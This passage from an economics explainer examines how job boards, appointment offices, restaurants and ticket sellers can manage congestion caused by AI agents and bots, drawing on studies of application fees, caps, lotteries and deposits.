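The timing of the information seems to matter. Bhole and colleagues describe an earlier LinkedIn experiment that showed the number only after someone had opened a job. Applications rose by 3.7% but didn't shift towards less crowded jobs, perhaps because people had already settled on the job they opened. Showing the age of a post also helps. When Facebook hid it, people sent 1.8% fewer applications, but a larger share went to jobs that were already crowded.

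An applicant count therefore spreads applications out without reducing them, and it isn't enough on its own. Job seekers on the site with the soft cap could already see roughly how much competition they faced, yet a tenth of the jobs still attracted 40% of the applications. Agents could make better use of the count than people do, since they can check every post. But it should update after every application, or they may all apply to the same post because it still shows few applicants.

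### When one person has several accounts

All these remedies assume that each person has only one account. Under a soft cap, five people with ten accounts each can fill all 50 places. The cap makes their extra applications more harmful, because they shut out 45 other people as well as wasting the recruiter's time. A limit of 20 applications a day becomes 200 for somebody with ten accounts. A job seeker could also use fake accounts to inflate a post's applicant count and scare off competitors.

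Signals can lose much of their value even when few people cheat. In the earlier example, each job received 250 applications, about six of them marked. Suppose 5% of applicants open 40 accounts each and mark all 40 of their applications. Each job then receives about 12 marks from these applicants and six from honest ones. The chance that a marked applicant would accept an offer falls from 100% to about 54%. No single employer would notice, because each sees only one mark from each person.

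A per-person limit is harder to evade with duplicate accounts in medical residency applications, because applicants go through a central service that sends programmes their exam scores and formal records. A job board with free accounts has much less protection. It can look for accounts that share a phone number, a device or a work history, but it needs some way of verifying people to enforce a firm limit.

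### What to watch after launch

With a soft cap, the most useful early figure is how long posts take to reach the cap. If the typical time drops from two days to 20 minutes, agents are probably taking the places, and the board should switch to a random draw before other applicants give up. The cap is too low if far more than 7% of employers reopen their posts, or if many of their hires come from the applicants who apply after reopening, so the board should track both.

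A job board that uses signals should compare how often applicants accept offers from jobs they marked and jobs they didn't. If the gap narrows, applicants are marking jobs they don't especially want or have found a way to get more marks. The board should also track the interview rate for unmarked applications. If that rate approaches zero, the signals have become a limit on applications, and the board should tell applicants so before they write more that nobody will read.

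## Hiring: charging for applications

A firm limit on applications stops everyone at the same number, even someone who has just found one more job that suits them well. A charge lets that person apply if they think the job is worth the price. The charge can be small. Much of the evidence comes from what appears to be a single freelance website, which the researchers don't name, where workers apply with tokens that cost 15 cents each.

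### Four ways to charge

| Charge | Who pays | Where the money goes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per application | Everyone who applies | Usually the job board | People drop the applications they care about least |
| Monthly allowance of free tokens, with more for sale | People who use up the allowance | The job board | Heavy users cut back, light users hardly notice |
| Bid for a top position | Winning bidders | The job board | Employers see keen applicants first |
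| Refundable deposit | Applicants the employer considers unserious | The board or a third party | People avoid jobs they don't qualify for |

Freelancer.com uses a version of the allowance, limiting how many applications each worker can send based on their membership plan. Cui and colleagues suggest these limits may explain why they saw no large jump in applications when the site launched its AI writing tool. But applications per coding job on the site had roughly doubled by 2024.

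A refundable deposit costs people more when they apply for jobs they aren't qualified for. Suppose a job board takes $2 with each application and returns it if the applicant meets the advertised requirements. A nurse who meets them 19 times out of 20 pays an average of 10 cents per application. Someone whose agent applies for everything and who meets them one time in five pays an average of $1.60. But an employer who keeps the forfeited deposits has a reason to declare everybody unqualified, so the board should not give that money to employers. It should also return the deposit automatically if the employer doesn't respond within, say, two weeks.

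Employers already make applicants spend effort when they ask for a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Qian and Yu show that these requirements can become very wasteful when some applicants are much better than others at using AI. An employer that ignores the burden on applicants may keep a requirement that no longer affects whom it hires, and meeting it can use up nearly everything the jobs are worth to applicants. A fee also costs applicants money, but somebody else receives it. Qian and Yu's model doesn't include payments, so we can't tell from it whether a fee would select better people.

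### Fewer applications, and more cautious ones

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion in Online Matching* (Huang, Burtch and colleagues, 2025) examines an online labour market that began charging workers to apply. Workers sent fewer applications, which saved employers screening time, and matching improved. Workers also concentrated on the jobs and employers that suited them best, and tried harder to stand out, for example by messaging employers directly. The site didn't assign the charge at random, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

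The charge also made workers more likely to apply for jobs that required familiar skills, and less likely to apply to employers who lived in another time zone or spoke another language. Applications outside someone's usual field tend to have worse odds, so a fee deters them most, but they are also how people change careers. A web designer who wants to move into data analysis may need to apply to 30 employers before one hires them.

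The direct messages may also stop being a good sign. They took effort when a person had to write each one, but an agent can send one with every application, which would move the crowding to the employer's inbox.

Filippas, Fradkin and Horton (2023), in *Subsidizing Job Search Considered Harmful*, studied what happens when applying gets cheaper. In late 2020, a freelance site randomly gave each of 753,609 new workers 20, 40, 60 or 80 free tokens. The usual grant was 20 tokens, worth $3, and each application took one to six. Over the first three months, workers who got 80 tokens sent 48% more applications than those who got 20. They were also nearly 30% more likely to get at least one job, though from a base of only about 1.5%. Their extra applications covered a wider range of work and succeeded less often.

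Filippas and colleagues found no sign that the larger grants crowded out other applicants, because the benefit was about the same after the site doubled the share of newcomers in the experiment. That comparison could detect newcomers taking jobs from one another but could easily miss jobs they took from established workers.

Even so, the researchers concluded that the extra tokens probably did more harm than good. Preparing an application took about 7.6 minutes, worth $1.90 at the median asking wage of $15 an hour. The extra earnings would have justified spending only 45 to 79 cents' worth of time per application, depending on the size of the grant.

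An agent nearly eliminates the $1.90, so the same grant could now leave newcomers better off. But the calculation leaves out employers, who have to deal with the extra applications.

By these figures, the fee made up only about a fifth of the old deterrent. Newcomers with the usual grant spent an average of 3.3 tokens, or about 50 cents, per application. Including the value of their time, each application cost them about $2.40. If an agent reduces the time to two cents' worth, the total falls to 52 cents. The site would then have to raise its fee nearly fivefold to deter applications as strongly as before.

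### Paying for the top of the list

*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) tested paid placement for job applications over five weeks in autumn 2021, with about 107,000 employers and 511,000 workers. Workers could bid tokens to "boost" an application into one of the top three places on the employer's list. Winners paid the lowest winning bid. Workers who lost their place before the employer had contacted them got their tokens back, and nobody paid if fewer than three workers bid.

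The site randomly divided employers into four groups, and workers didn't know which group an employer was in. Some employers saw a "Highly Interested" label on boosted applications and could hover over it to learn that the worker had paid. One group saw that label but not the "Best Match" labels that the site's algorithm normally adds.

| What employers saw | Share of employers | Increase in a boosted applicant's chance of getting the job |
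|---|---|---|
| Boosted applications on top, with the label | 35% | 41% |
| The same, but without "Best Match" labels | 15% | 42% |
| Boosted applications on top, without the label | 15% | 33% |
| The usual list | 35% | No effect, by design |

The top position therefore produced about 80% of the 41% increase, and telling employers that the worker was keen enough to pay produced the rest. The site could have given applicants most of that advantage by moving them up the list for free.

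Boosting couldn't have influenced the employers who saw the usual list, so their hiring shows what kind of applicant pays. They hired from about 3% of boosted applications and 1.5% of the others. Before the experiment, boosters were getting more invitations and more work than other applicants. They also chose carefully where to boost, since their boosted applications did better than their unboosted ones. Among boosters who sent at least five applications, the median worker boosted about one in six.

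Paying may have appealed to strong applicants because a boost helped people get interviews but didn't improve their chances in them. A weak applicant who expects to fail the interview gains little from paying for a better chance of getting one.

However, Filippas and colleagues found no significant change in how many workers employers hired, how long hiring took, how much employers spent or how they rated workers. When boosted applications were labeled and listed first, the chance that an unboosted one led to a hire fell from 1.5% to about 1.3%. Boosting changed who got the jobs without creating more of them. It may have saved employers time, but the researchers couldn't measure that. LaMontagne reports in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* that employers who saw which applications were boosted were more likely to rehire the same worker, which would suggest somewhat better matches.

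The experiment can't show whether boosting reduces the number of applications, because workers applied without knowing how the employer would see them. There is little reason to expect it to, since a boost is an optional extra. Agents could also spoil the signal by bidding a few tokens on every application, because losing bidders aren't charged. The label would then no longer single out the one job in six that a worker cared about most.

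Another paid signal did increase the number of hires. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studied an "available now" badge that workers could rent for two tokens a week. The badge didn't affect their position in search results. Employers who could see it formed 2.6% more contracts than those who couldn't, and workers without it didn't lose out overall. The site already let workers state their availability for free, but by then 89% of them claimed to be available for more than 30 hours a week, up from 45% when the feature was new. The badge helped because employers had been inviting people who were too busy to accept. Employers have less to learn from a payment to boost an application, because the worker has already applied.

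### Comparing a cost with a limit

*Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets* (Magnac and He, 2020) compares the two remedies directly. In 2013, the Toulouse School of Economics used a central procedure to match 129 applicants with seven master's programmes. Each applicant submitted a ranked list of programmes under three sets of rules, knowing that the school would use one of the three sets.

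When applications were free and unlimited, programmes received an average of 75 each. Limiting students to four applications each reduced that average by 13, and requiring a motivation letter for each application after the third reduced it by 16. Neither rule significantly harmed the quality of the matches. This was an easy test, though, because the students' preferences varied so much that 85% got their first choice under every set of rules.

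Magnac and He then used the students' preferences to simulate other rules. Adding a tiny cost to each application after the first halved the number of candidates that programmes had to screen per place, from about 4.2 to about 2.1, without harming the matches. To get the same reduction from a limit on applications, the school would have had to allow each student only two. In the simulation, that limit left about one student without a place and gave one or two others a worse match than under free, unlimited applications.

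A cost works better here because students drop the applications least likely to matter, such as one to a programme they would join only if three better ones rejected them. Under a limit of four, a student with four acceptable programmes has no reason to apply to fewer, even if the fourth application is almost pointless. The simulated students weighed these odds perfectly, but the real ones didn't. Agents might come closer than the real students did if their users let them decide when to stop applying.

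Requiring motivation letters would be a poor choice today because a student could have AI write them all, so a small fee would have to replace them. There is still little evidence from ordinary job boards. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Online Job Application Time Costs, Applicant Quality, and Employee Retention in Bangladesh* describes a trial that requires some applicants to take a job-related quiz before applying, but it gives no results yet. An agent might also be able to take the quiz for the applicant.

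### Who loses and who profits

A $1 fee takes four minutes to earn at $15 an hour and half an hour at $2. An unemployed person who sends 40 applications a month would pay $40. Even small charges can make people give up. In the free-token experiment, many newcomers stopped applying just as their grant ran out.

A free monthly allowance protects most of these people if it covers what a careful applicant needs. The board could give a larger allowance to people who have just lost a job or are entering a new occupation. That would also offset some of the caution that Huang and colleagues found.

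The law in many places restricts charging applicants. California's Labor Code forbids employers to require payment from job applicants. Britain's Employment Agencies Act 1973 generally forbids agencies to charge people for finding them work or trying to, with exceptions for performers, models and some others. The International Labour Organization's Private Employment Agencies Convention of 1997 sets a similar rule for the countries that have ratified it, though governments can authorise exceptions. Countries differ on whether a job board counts as an agency and whether these rules cover freelancers. Selling optional visibility, as LinkedIn does through its paid membership, may be easier to defend than charging for applications.

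Charging also gives the board a reason to tolerate congestion, or even encourage it. When the freelance site Upwork changed what it charged for application tokens, one user surveyed others about the new policy. Entrepreneur reports that 55% of the 463 respondents gave it the lowest possible score, though angry users are more likely to answer such a survey. One freelancer complained that people had "nowhere else to go", because rival sites listed far fewer jobs. A board without serious competitors can raise its prices and keep its applicants.

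A job board's temptation to profit from hopeless applications depends on how it earns its money. During the boost experiment, workers sent about 3.4 million applications without an invitation. If each had cost 50 cents and workers had bought all their tokens, the site would have received $1.7 million. Employers spent about $36 million on those jobs, so even a 10% commission would have earned the site about twice as much. A site that earns such commissions has more to gain from successful hires than from hopeless applications, unlike a board that depends mainly on selling tokens.

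Ghost jobs are a bigger problem when applications cost money. An employer who receives a $1 fee per application would earn $400 from a fake job that attracts 400 applicants, so employers should never receive the fees. Even if the job board keeps the money, applicants to a fake job have paid for nothing, so the board should refund the fee whenever nobody reads the application.

Charging employers avoids the legal problem and most of the unfairness. A fee for each posting makes ghost jobs more expensive. A charge for each application after the first 100 gives employers a reason to state requirements clearly and close the posting once they have enough candidates. But neither gives applicants who use agents a reason to send fewer applications.

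### Choosing a price for a mid-sized job board

A hypothetical job board has 2,000 openings and 20,000 active job seekers a month. Of these, 18,000 apply by hand and send ten applications each. The other 2,000 use agents and send 160 each. Together they send 500,000 applications, or 250 per opening. Recruiters can properly read only 50 per opening, so each application has a 20% chance of being read.

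The board gives everyone 15 free applications a month and considers selling more. Everyone who applies by hand stays within the allowance. Agent users currently send 290,000 applications beyond it, each taking two cents' worth of effort. If an application has a 20% chance of being read, they would send any that would be worth at least 10 cents to them if read. Suppose half of the 290,000 would be worth at least $1.10 if read and a quarter at least $2.10, with the share halving for each extra dollar. The table shows what happens once agent users have adjusted to the price and the better odds.

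| Price per extra application | Applications per opening | Share read | Extra applications sold | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 250 | 20% | – | $0 |
| $0.25 | 183 | 27% | 157,000 | $39,000 |
| $0.50 | 156 | 32% | 101,000 | $51,000 |
| $1 | 130 | 39% | 50,000 | $50,000 |
| $2 | 112 | 45% | 14,000 | $27,000 |

A price of $1 is reasonable. It nearly doubles the share of applications that recruiters read. Raising it to $2 would remove only 18 more applications per opening and make it much harder for someone to send a 16th application that matters. People who apply by hand pay nothing, and recruiters read about four of their ten applications instead of two. Agent users send about 40 applications each instead of 160 and pay $25 a month. Recruiters read about 15 of those, down from 32.

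To protect applicants from ghost jobs, the board could charge $2.60 per application and refund it if nobody reads the application. Since an application has a 39% chance of being read, the average payment is still about $1, so the number of applications stays about the same. The board then earns money only when recruiters read applications, which also makes congestion less profitable. The board would have to count an application as read only when a recruiter shortlists or declines it, because an employer's software could open all of them automatically.

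If the law forbids the charge, the board can make the 15 applications a firm limit. That would leave 105 applications per opening, fewer than at any price in the table. The charge is therefore useful mainly because it lets people send the extra applications they value most. The board could also charge employers 25 cents for each application after the first 100, so an employer with 250 applications would pay $37.50.

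Duplicate accounts would weaken the allowance just as they weaken a limit. The allowance may also have to shrink as more job seekers use agents. If all 20,000 job seekers used their 15 free applications, the board would have 150 applications per opening even before it sold any extra ones. An allowance of ten would reduce that to 100.

The board can't know in advance how much people value their extra applications, so it should try charging 50 cents in one group of occupations and $1 in another for a few months. It should track the share of applications that recruiters read and the number of people who get work in an occupation that is new to them. If that number falls, the board could give career changers a larger allowance before it considers cutting the price for everyone.

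## Reservations and appointments: removing the advantage of being fastest

A job board could charge for applications, but a visa office is supposed to treat rich and poor alike, and many restaurants take bookings for free. Most visa offices and restaurants serve whoever asks first. Online, this favours people whose software keeps checking for openings.

### Why software wins the race

Suppose somebody cancels a restaurant reservation at a random moment. One diner checks the booking page every ten minutes, and another has an agent that checks every ten seconds. The first diner sees the free table before the agent does about one time in 120. If a third diner gets an agent that checks every second, it beats the ten-second agent 19 times out of 20. That agent sends the page 3,600 requests an hour, compared with the first diner's six, without making any more tables available.

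Releasing slots at unannounced times makes things worse for people, because only software can watch a page all day. A fixed release time lets people be ready, but software still fills in the form faster.

### How a reseller moves a slot to a client

*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes resellers who take free appointments and sell them. People paid up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. At prestigious Chinese hospitals, resellers charged up to 50 times the official price of a ticket to see a doctor.

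An identity check at the door doesn't stop this. The reseller's software books every open slot under invented names. When a client pays, the reseller cancels one of those bookings, the slot reappears on the website, and the software immediately rebooks it in the client's name. The client then arrives with a matching passport. Unsold slots may stay booked under invented names, which helps explain why the consulates had no free appointments and many no-shows.

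The German Foreign Office tried adding slots, outsourcing the service to private firms, allocating some slots by email and waiting before it put cancelled slots back online, but resellers stayed in business. Waiting doesn't help much because the reseller's software is still the fastest when the slot reappears.

Preventing name changes wouldn't be enough either. In *Allocation of online appointments*, Hagenbach and Kübler (2021) point out that a reseller who always books first can collect clients' names beforehand and book directly for them. People then can't get a slot without using the reseller.

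### Drawing names instead

Hakimov and colleagues propose a batch lottery. The office collects applications over a set period, such as a day, and accepts one per identity. If there are more applications than slots, it draws names at random. If someone cancels, the office adds the slot to the next draw instead of offering it for immediate booking.

Suppose an office assigns 20 slots by lottery and 100 people want one. Ten of them pay a reseller to apply for them, and the reseller also enters 400 false names. Each of the 500 applications then has a 4% chance. On average, 16 slots go to false names, but the reseller can't give those slots to clients, whose passports show different names. If the reseller cancels the slots, they go into the next draw, where a client has the same chance as everyone else.

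| Booking rule | Chance for a reseller's client | Chance for someone applying directly | Clients who get a slot, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with the reseller taking all 20 slots | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Batch lottery, no false names | 20% | 20% | 2 |
| Batch lottery, 400 false names | 4% | 4% | 0.4 on average |

At $50 per successful client, the false names therefore cut the reseller's own expected income from $100 to $20. Clients also never have a better chance than people who apply directly, so nobody has a reason to pay the reseller.

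The lottery works only if staff check names at the appointment. If they don't, the reseller can sell all 16 slots it won under false names. Hagenbach and Kübler say this happens at major sporting events, where organisers allocate tickets by lottery but can't always check identities at the entrance.

Hagenbach and Kübler recommend the system for French prefectures, where foreigners need appointments to renew their residence permits. They suggest collecting applications for about a week, which gives people time to log in. The prefecture would also learn how many people want an appointment, whereas a first-come system records only those who get one. Unsuccessful applicants could receive proof that they had tried, which they need if they ask a court to order an appointment. Applicants could also rank the available times, and the computer would go through the applicants in random order, giving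 each their highest-ranked time that is still free.

A lottery can leave an unlucky person waiting for a long time. At the clinic with 100 appointments for 400 patients, each patient would have a 25% chance in a daily draw. If those odds stayed the same, 24% of patients would still have no appointment after five draws. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra lottery tickets to people who have waited longer or have urgent needs. A clinic would also need a separate route for patients who can't safely wait for a draw.

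### Paying to prevent a flood

The theory behind the lottery assumes a single reseller, who decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the market and then sets a price. Each person who wants a slot either applies once or pays the reseller, who refunds them if it can't get a slot. All slots are equally good, false names are free, and the office can't recognise them. Under first come, first served, the reseller can book everything before anyone else, so people who value a slot at more than the price buy one and the rest get nothing. Under the lottery, there is an equilibrium (a situation where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) in which the reseller stays out and everyone applies directly.

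In the appendix to the published paper, Hakimov and colleagues prove that a second equilibrium can exist. In it, the reseller threatens to flood the draw with false names unless at least one person buys. If someone does, the reseller submits only clients' applications. In the example above, one purchase would raise everybody's chance from 4% to 20%. Somebody who badly needs a slot might pay for that, even though their odds would be no better than anyone else's.

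Each person would rather someone else paid the reseller, which limits the reseller's income. When there are more people than slots, the reseller's expected revenue per draw is at most 55% of the highest value anyone could place on a slot. If that value is $100, a reseller whose costs exceed $55 per draw stays out. An agent that fills in forms cheaply could bring costs below that level, so the second equilibrium may matter more now than when the researchers called it unrealistic.

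With a small deposit, the reseller's threat to flood the draw is no longer credible, because the office would charge for each slot that goes to a name nobody uses. Hakimov and colleagues prove that with any such deposit, the reseller stays out in every equilibrium of their model.

### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues tested both systems with 240 people in Berlin, divided into groups of five appointment seekers and one reseller. Each round had four slots, and either three or all five seekers needed one. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker, and entering the market cost the reseller 150 points. Every group played 40 rounds, and the rule or the number of active seekers changed every five rounds. The table shows the last five rounds under each combination, after participants had gained experience.

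| Rule and demand | Resellers who entered | Average reseller profit | Average seeker payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, five seekers | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| First come, first served, three seekers | 47% | about −20 | 55 |
| Batch lottery, five seekers | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Batch lottery, three seekers | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

The profit figures include resellers who stayed out and earned nothing. When there were five seekers, the researchers adjusted the seekers' payoffs upwards, because one of the five had to miss out.

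Resellers took a while to understand the lottery. With five seekers, 29 of 40 resellers entered in the first lottery round but only six in the last. Some of those who entered tried flooding the draw, but seekers were no more likely to buy after the reseller had flooded the previous round. The results therefore gave little support to the second equilibrium.

When five seekers competed, both systems eventually filled about 90% of the slots. Under first come, first served, people who valued a slot more were somewhat more likely to get one, because they were more willing to pay the reseller. A public office that wants equal access would not count that as an advantage.

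The experiment is good evidence that the lottery removes the profit from reselling, though every group used the two systems in the same order. Personal agents could make it common for people to enter draws for slots they might not need. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone who applied needed a slot and could apply only once.

### The time people spend queuing

Even without resellers, a race takes up people's time. Huang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Born to wait?*, measured this with 344 students in Nanjing. In each eight-minute round, the students could compete for a slot or earn money by counting dots in squares, but not both at once. Under the queue rule, they had to stay on the booking screen to keep their place, while under the lottery rule they could press a button and go back to counting.

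In groups of seven competing for two slots, students under the queue rule spent almost two-thirds of the first four minutes on the booking screen and counted 2.2 squares correctly, compared with 6.8 under the lottery rule. Over the whole round, each group lost 1,243 points in earnings to time on the booking screen under the queue rule and 101 under the lottery rule. A slot was worth 400 to 600 points, so the loss under the queue rule equaled the value of about two and a half slots. At most three students per group got a slot, including one who took a slot that became free later in the round.

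In the 2023 draft, the queue was no better than the lottery at giving slots to the students who valued them most, though economists often defend queues on the grounds that people who need something more will wait longer. Most students queued either almost the whole time or hardly at all, whatever the slot was worth to them. The published version, Huang, Liu and Zhang (2025), covers two experiments and finds that the queue allocated slots better than the lottery, but the time lost to queueing still made it worse overall. Showing people the queue's length helped them coordinate, but they also switched tasks more often, which cancelled the gain.

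An agent can wait in a queue without taking up its user's time, so people with agents don't lose earnings by waiting. But a long wait then no longer shows that somebody needs the slot, which removes the case for using a queue. People without agents still have to give up their time, and will probably lose the slot to an agent anyway.

Huang and colleagues also tried letting students choose between a queue for half the slots and a lottery for the other half. In two versions of this experiment, 59% and 54% chose the lottery. Students for whom a slot was worth more were more likely to choose the queue. An office could use this arrangement to introduce a lottery gradually, but if agents can join the queue, the queue's half of the slots would go to people with fast software.

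### Driving tests in Great Britain

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests in Great Britain, has mainly restricted who may book and how often a booking can change. It still releases tests to whoever books first. The wait matters because many jobs require a licence, including one in three care roles, according to the Centre for Social Justice's *Twenty one-week driving test backlog locks NEETs out of a job*. (NEETs are young people not in education, employment or training.)

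In DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services*, the government says that bots and third parties make some learners pay more than the official fee and block tests for many others. That fee is £62 on weekdays and £75 on evenings, weekends and bank holidays. DVSA consulted on the booking rules in 2025, and Oreschnick's *Changes to booking system* (2025) announced the full results that December. DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* says most learners wanted full control of their bookings.

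The new rules arrived in stages, as DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* and its bulletins set out:

| Date in 2026 | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Up to six changes to a booking | Two changes |
| 12 May | Learner or instructor can book and manage a test | Only the learner can |
| 9 June | No such limit on moving a test between centres | Only to one of the three nearest centres |

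The limit on locations stops people from booking at a quiet, distant centre just to get a place in the system and then moving the test to a busy city. Learners must also declare that they are booking only their own test. The rules bar both the companies that used to find and book cancelled tests for learners and the instructors who booked tests for their pupils. Jervis reports in *New driving test changes arrive to battle the backlog* that instructors weren't impressed.

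These rules make it harder to sell a test openly, but speed still matters. A learner who has used both changes can cancel and rebook. Learners get a full refund if they cancel with at least ten working days' notice, according to IOTA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in spring 2026*, so a reseller prepared to break the rules can cancel an unsold test in time and get all the money back. Swaps between learners, which DVSA discussed in *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), also need care because they are another way to move a test from one name to another.

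Jervis reports in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* that waits were below 20 weeks in October 2026, down from a maximum of 24. The fall is weak evidence that the changes to the booking rules worked, because DVSA was also adding capacity. It delivered more than 158,000 additional tests between June 2025 and March 2026, or about 16,000 a month. Jervis puts the number of tests over the past year at roughly 2.16 million, so the additional tests made up about 9% of an average month's total, enough to shorten the wait without any change in the rules.

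Filling unused driving tests could also help a little. The Leamington Observer's *More Than 64,500 Driving Test Appointments Missed As New Rules Introduced* reports how many went unused in a year, about 3% of the number conducted. Filling all of them would add less than the extra tests did.

The rules are less clear for a learner with a personal agent. *UK driving test rule changes May 2026*, from the tyre retailer Blackcircles, says that parents, instructors and others can still help, as long as the learner completes the booking. An agent that watches the page and alerts the learner might satisfy that condition, although it does the same job as the cancellation finders that DVSA wants to remove. If the agent also completes the booking, DVSA has to decide whether the learner or an unofficial service made it.

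DVSA could avoid much of that question by drawing lots for cancelled tests. Learners who wanted an earlier date would register once, and each evening the agency would draw from those registered for each centre. Checking the page hundreds of times a day would be pointless. Learners without an agent would have the same chance of an earlier test as everyone else, though the draw wouldn't shorten the average wait.

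### Restaurant tables in autumn 2026

Restaurant reservations set off a similar race, with fewer identity checks. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco when it released a month of tables at noon. They were gone within about 90 seconds. Barmann suspected bots, but many people clicking at noon could have had the same effect.

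Clearer evidence comes from New York. In August 2026, the booking platform Resy banned an entrepreneur whose AI agent was looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib "hundreds of times every hour", as Jackson (2026) reports in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*. If a thousand diners had agents that each checked 300 times an hour, Resy would receive 7.2 million requests a day for one restaurant.

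Resy could deal with that traffic by limiting each account to, say, ten searches an hour. That would also reduce agents' advantage, but an agent could still use its full allowance every hour of the day, much as it could with daily limits on job applications. Banning accounts is a stronger deterrent, but it catches only conspicuous users, and they can return with new accounts.

New York's 2024 law generally forbids third-party services to list, advertise, promote or sell a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. The obvious target is a website that auctions tables. The law seems a poor fit for a diner whose own agent books a table for that diner to use, because the diner isn't selling anything. A company that advertises an agent by promising tables at particular restaurants is harder to classify, because it may be promoting reservations or arranging them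 for payment. Whether the law applies would depend on how a court read its definition of a reservation service, and on whether the customer pays for a table or for general-purpose software.

### A reseller and a diner's own agent

A reseller and a personal agent can both take a table within a second, but they cause different problems. The reseller takes tables without knowing who will use them, resells them and may leave some empty. The agent's user wants to eat and pays the restaurant, but displaces another diner. Most of the unfairness here comes from unequal access to good agents. It would shrink if everyone had one, but traffic to the booking page would grow.

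Agents also make it easy for people to book a table before they are sure they will go. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the New York restaurant Golden Steer, said AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five for a party of two (Grub Street, cited by Barmann). This is one restaurateur's impression, and the restaurant may not notice that a booking was made by AI when it goes smoothly.

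A lottery removes the race, but it could encourage more of these half-hearted requests, and each one still lowers everyone else's chance. Suppose 100 people really want one of 20 tables, and another 400 have told their agents to enter every draw in town. Each entry has a 4% chance, as it did with 400 false names, but an identity check doesn't stop these 400 because they are real people using their own names. On average they win 16 of the tables, and some will cancel or fail to appear.

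The restaurant can respond by making entries scarce. If the platform limits each person to one draw per evening, an agent has to choose the restaurant its user wants most. The limit works like a preference signal and, like one, fails when someone has several accounts.

### What deposits can do

A refundable deposit helps discourage casual bookings. Suppose an agent books tables for two at three restaurants for Saturday, and its user picks one at six that evening. With no deposit, keeping the two spare tables until then costs the user nothing. With a deposit of $25 per person, keeping them costs $100, so the user has good reason to decide earlier.

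If the restaurants refund deposits until Friday evening, the agent can hold all three tables until then and cancel two just before the deadline. Agents may be better than people at remembering to do that. The restaurants still benefit because they have a day to fill the tables. They should base the deadline on how long it takes to refill a table.

Deposits do less to stop resellers. Hakimov and colleagues give an example with 15 slots, 20 people who value a slot at 10 to 100, and a reseller who pays 100 to enter the market. The office takes a deposit of 2 for each slot. Even if the reseller loses the deposit on every slot it transfers to a client, it can charge 28, sell about 14 slots and make a profit of 259. People pay because buying improves their chances. Someone barely willing to pay 28 has a 97% chance of getting a slot through the reseller, compared with 21% by applying directly.

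The deposit would have to be about ten times as high to remove that profit, even if the reseller couldn't raise its price. A public office could hardly charge that much to people who have trouble paying, although they would get it back by attending. And if the office refunds deposits on early cancellation, as DVSA refunds the test fee, the reseller can cancel and rebook without losing even the 2.

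Enforcing deposits also takes work. Barmann reports that restaurants trying to charge cancellation fees can receive emails of several pages, written as if by a lawyer, demanding the money back. Deposits may therefore shift some of the congestion from the booking page to the manager's inbox. Stating the terms clearly at booking and automatically refunding early cancellations would reduce these disputes.

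### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on resellers | Effect on personal agents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch lottery | Removes their advantage if staff check names | Removes the advantage of speed | Casual entries lower everyone's odds |
| Refundable deposit | Small, especially with refunds for early cancellation | Discourages spare bookings | Deters people short of cash |
| Named booking | Makes transfers harder | None | Resellers can cancel and rebook, or collect names first |
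| Phone-only booking | Removes the advantage of web bots | Small if the agent can phone | Ties up staff and excludes some callers |
| Ban on automated booking | Raises their costs | Stops agents that are easy to detect | Careful agents look like people |
| Ban on resale | Closes open marketplaces | None if the user keeps the table | Private sales continue |

Phone-only booking used to slow everyone down equally. But Google's Duplex began phoning restaurants for users in 2018, and an agent can redial all day as easily as it can refresh a page. Answering 500 two-minute calls takes staff almost 17 hours, whereas a website could turn most of those people away using almost no staff time. Phone-only booking also excludes many deaf people and people who can't make calls at work.

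A ban on automated booking can hurt people who rely on software because of a disability, and it rewards agents that hide that they are automated. Some platforms may prefer to admit declared agents, which identify themselves and accept limits.

For scarce tables or appointments, combining a lottery with name checks and a modest deposit addresses more of these weaknesses than any single remedy. A restaurant could collect requests until 6 p.m., draw names, and give winners until noon the next day to pay the deposit. It would put cancelled and unclaimed tables into the next draw. For an ordinary table on a quiet Tuesday, first come, first served is simpler and does no harm.

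Same-day cancellations need a quicker procedure, because a table that becomes free at five can't wait for the next day's draw. The restaurant could keep a list of people who want a table that evening and have agreed in advance to take one, then draw a name as soon as somebody cancels. Drawing a name avoids alerting everyone at once, which would let the fastest agent win again. But if only two people were on the list and one was a reseller's client, the reseller could cancel a booking and have an even chance of passing the table to that client. When the list is short, the restaurant should therefore give late cancellations to people who walk in.

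## Tickets: raising the price, limiting resale or banning bots

Artists often price concert tickets far below what many fans would pay. Buyers can resell them at a profit, so it is worth running bots to buy them.

### How much a cheap ticket is worth to a reseller

Suppose an artist sells 10,000 tickets at $100 each, and each one resells for $400. If resellers buy them all, they make $3 million before expenses, so they can spend almost that much on software, staff and accounts and still profit. If the seller allows four tickets per account, a reseller makes $1,200 from each account that gets all four.

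The formula for an overloaded channel gives a rough estimate of the traffic. If each attempt costs two cents and tickets go to attempts at random, resellers make 150 million attempts. If the artist charges $380 instead, the prize shrinks to $200,000 and the number of attempts falls to 10 million. In practice, one ticketing platform blocked more than 40 million bot attempts in a month, according to British government research cited in *The bots are stealing the last human part of music* (Anderson, 2026).

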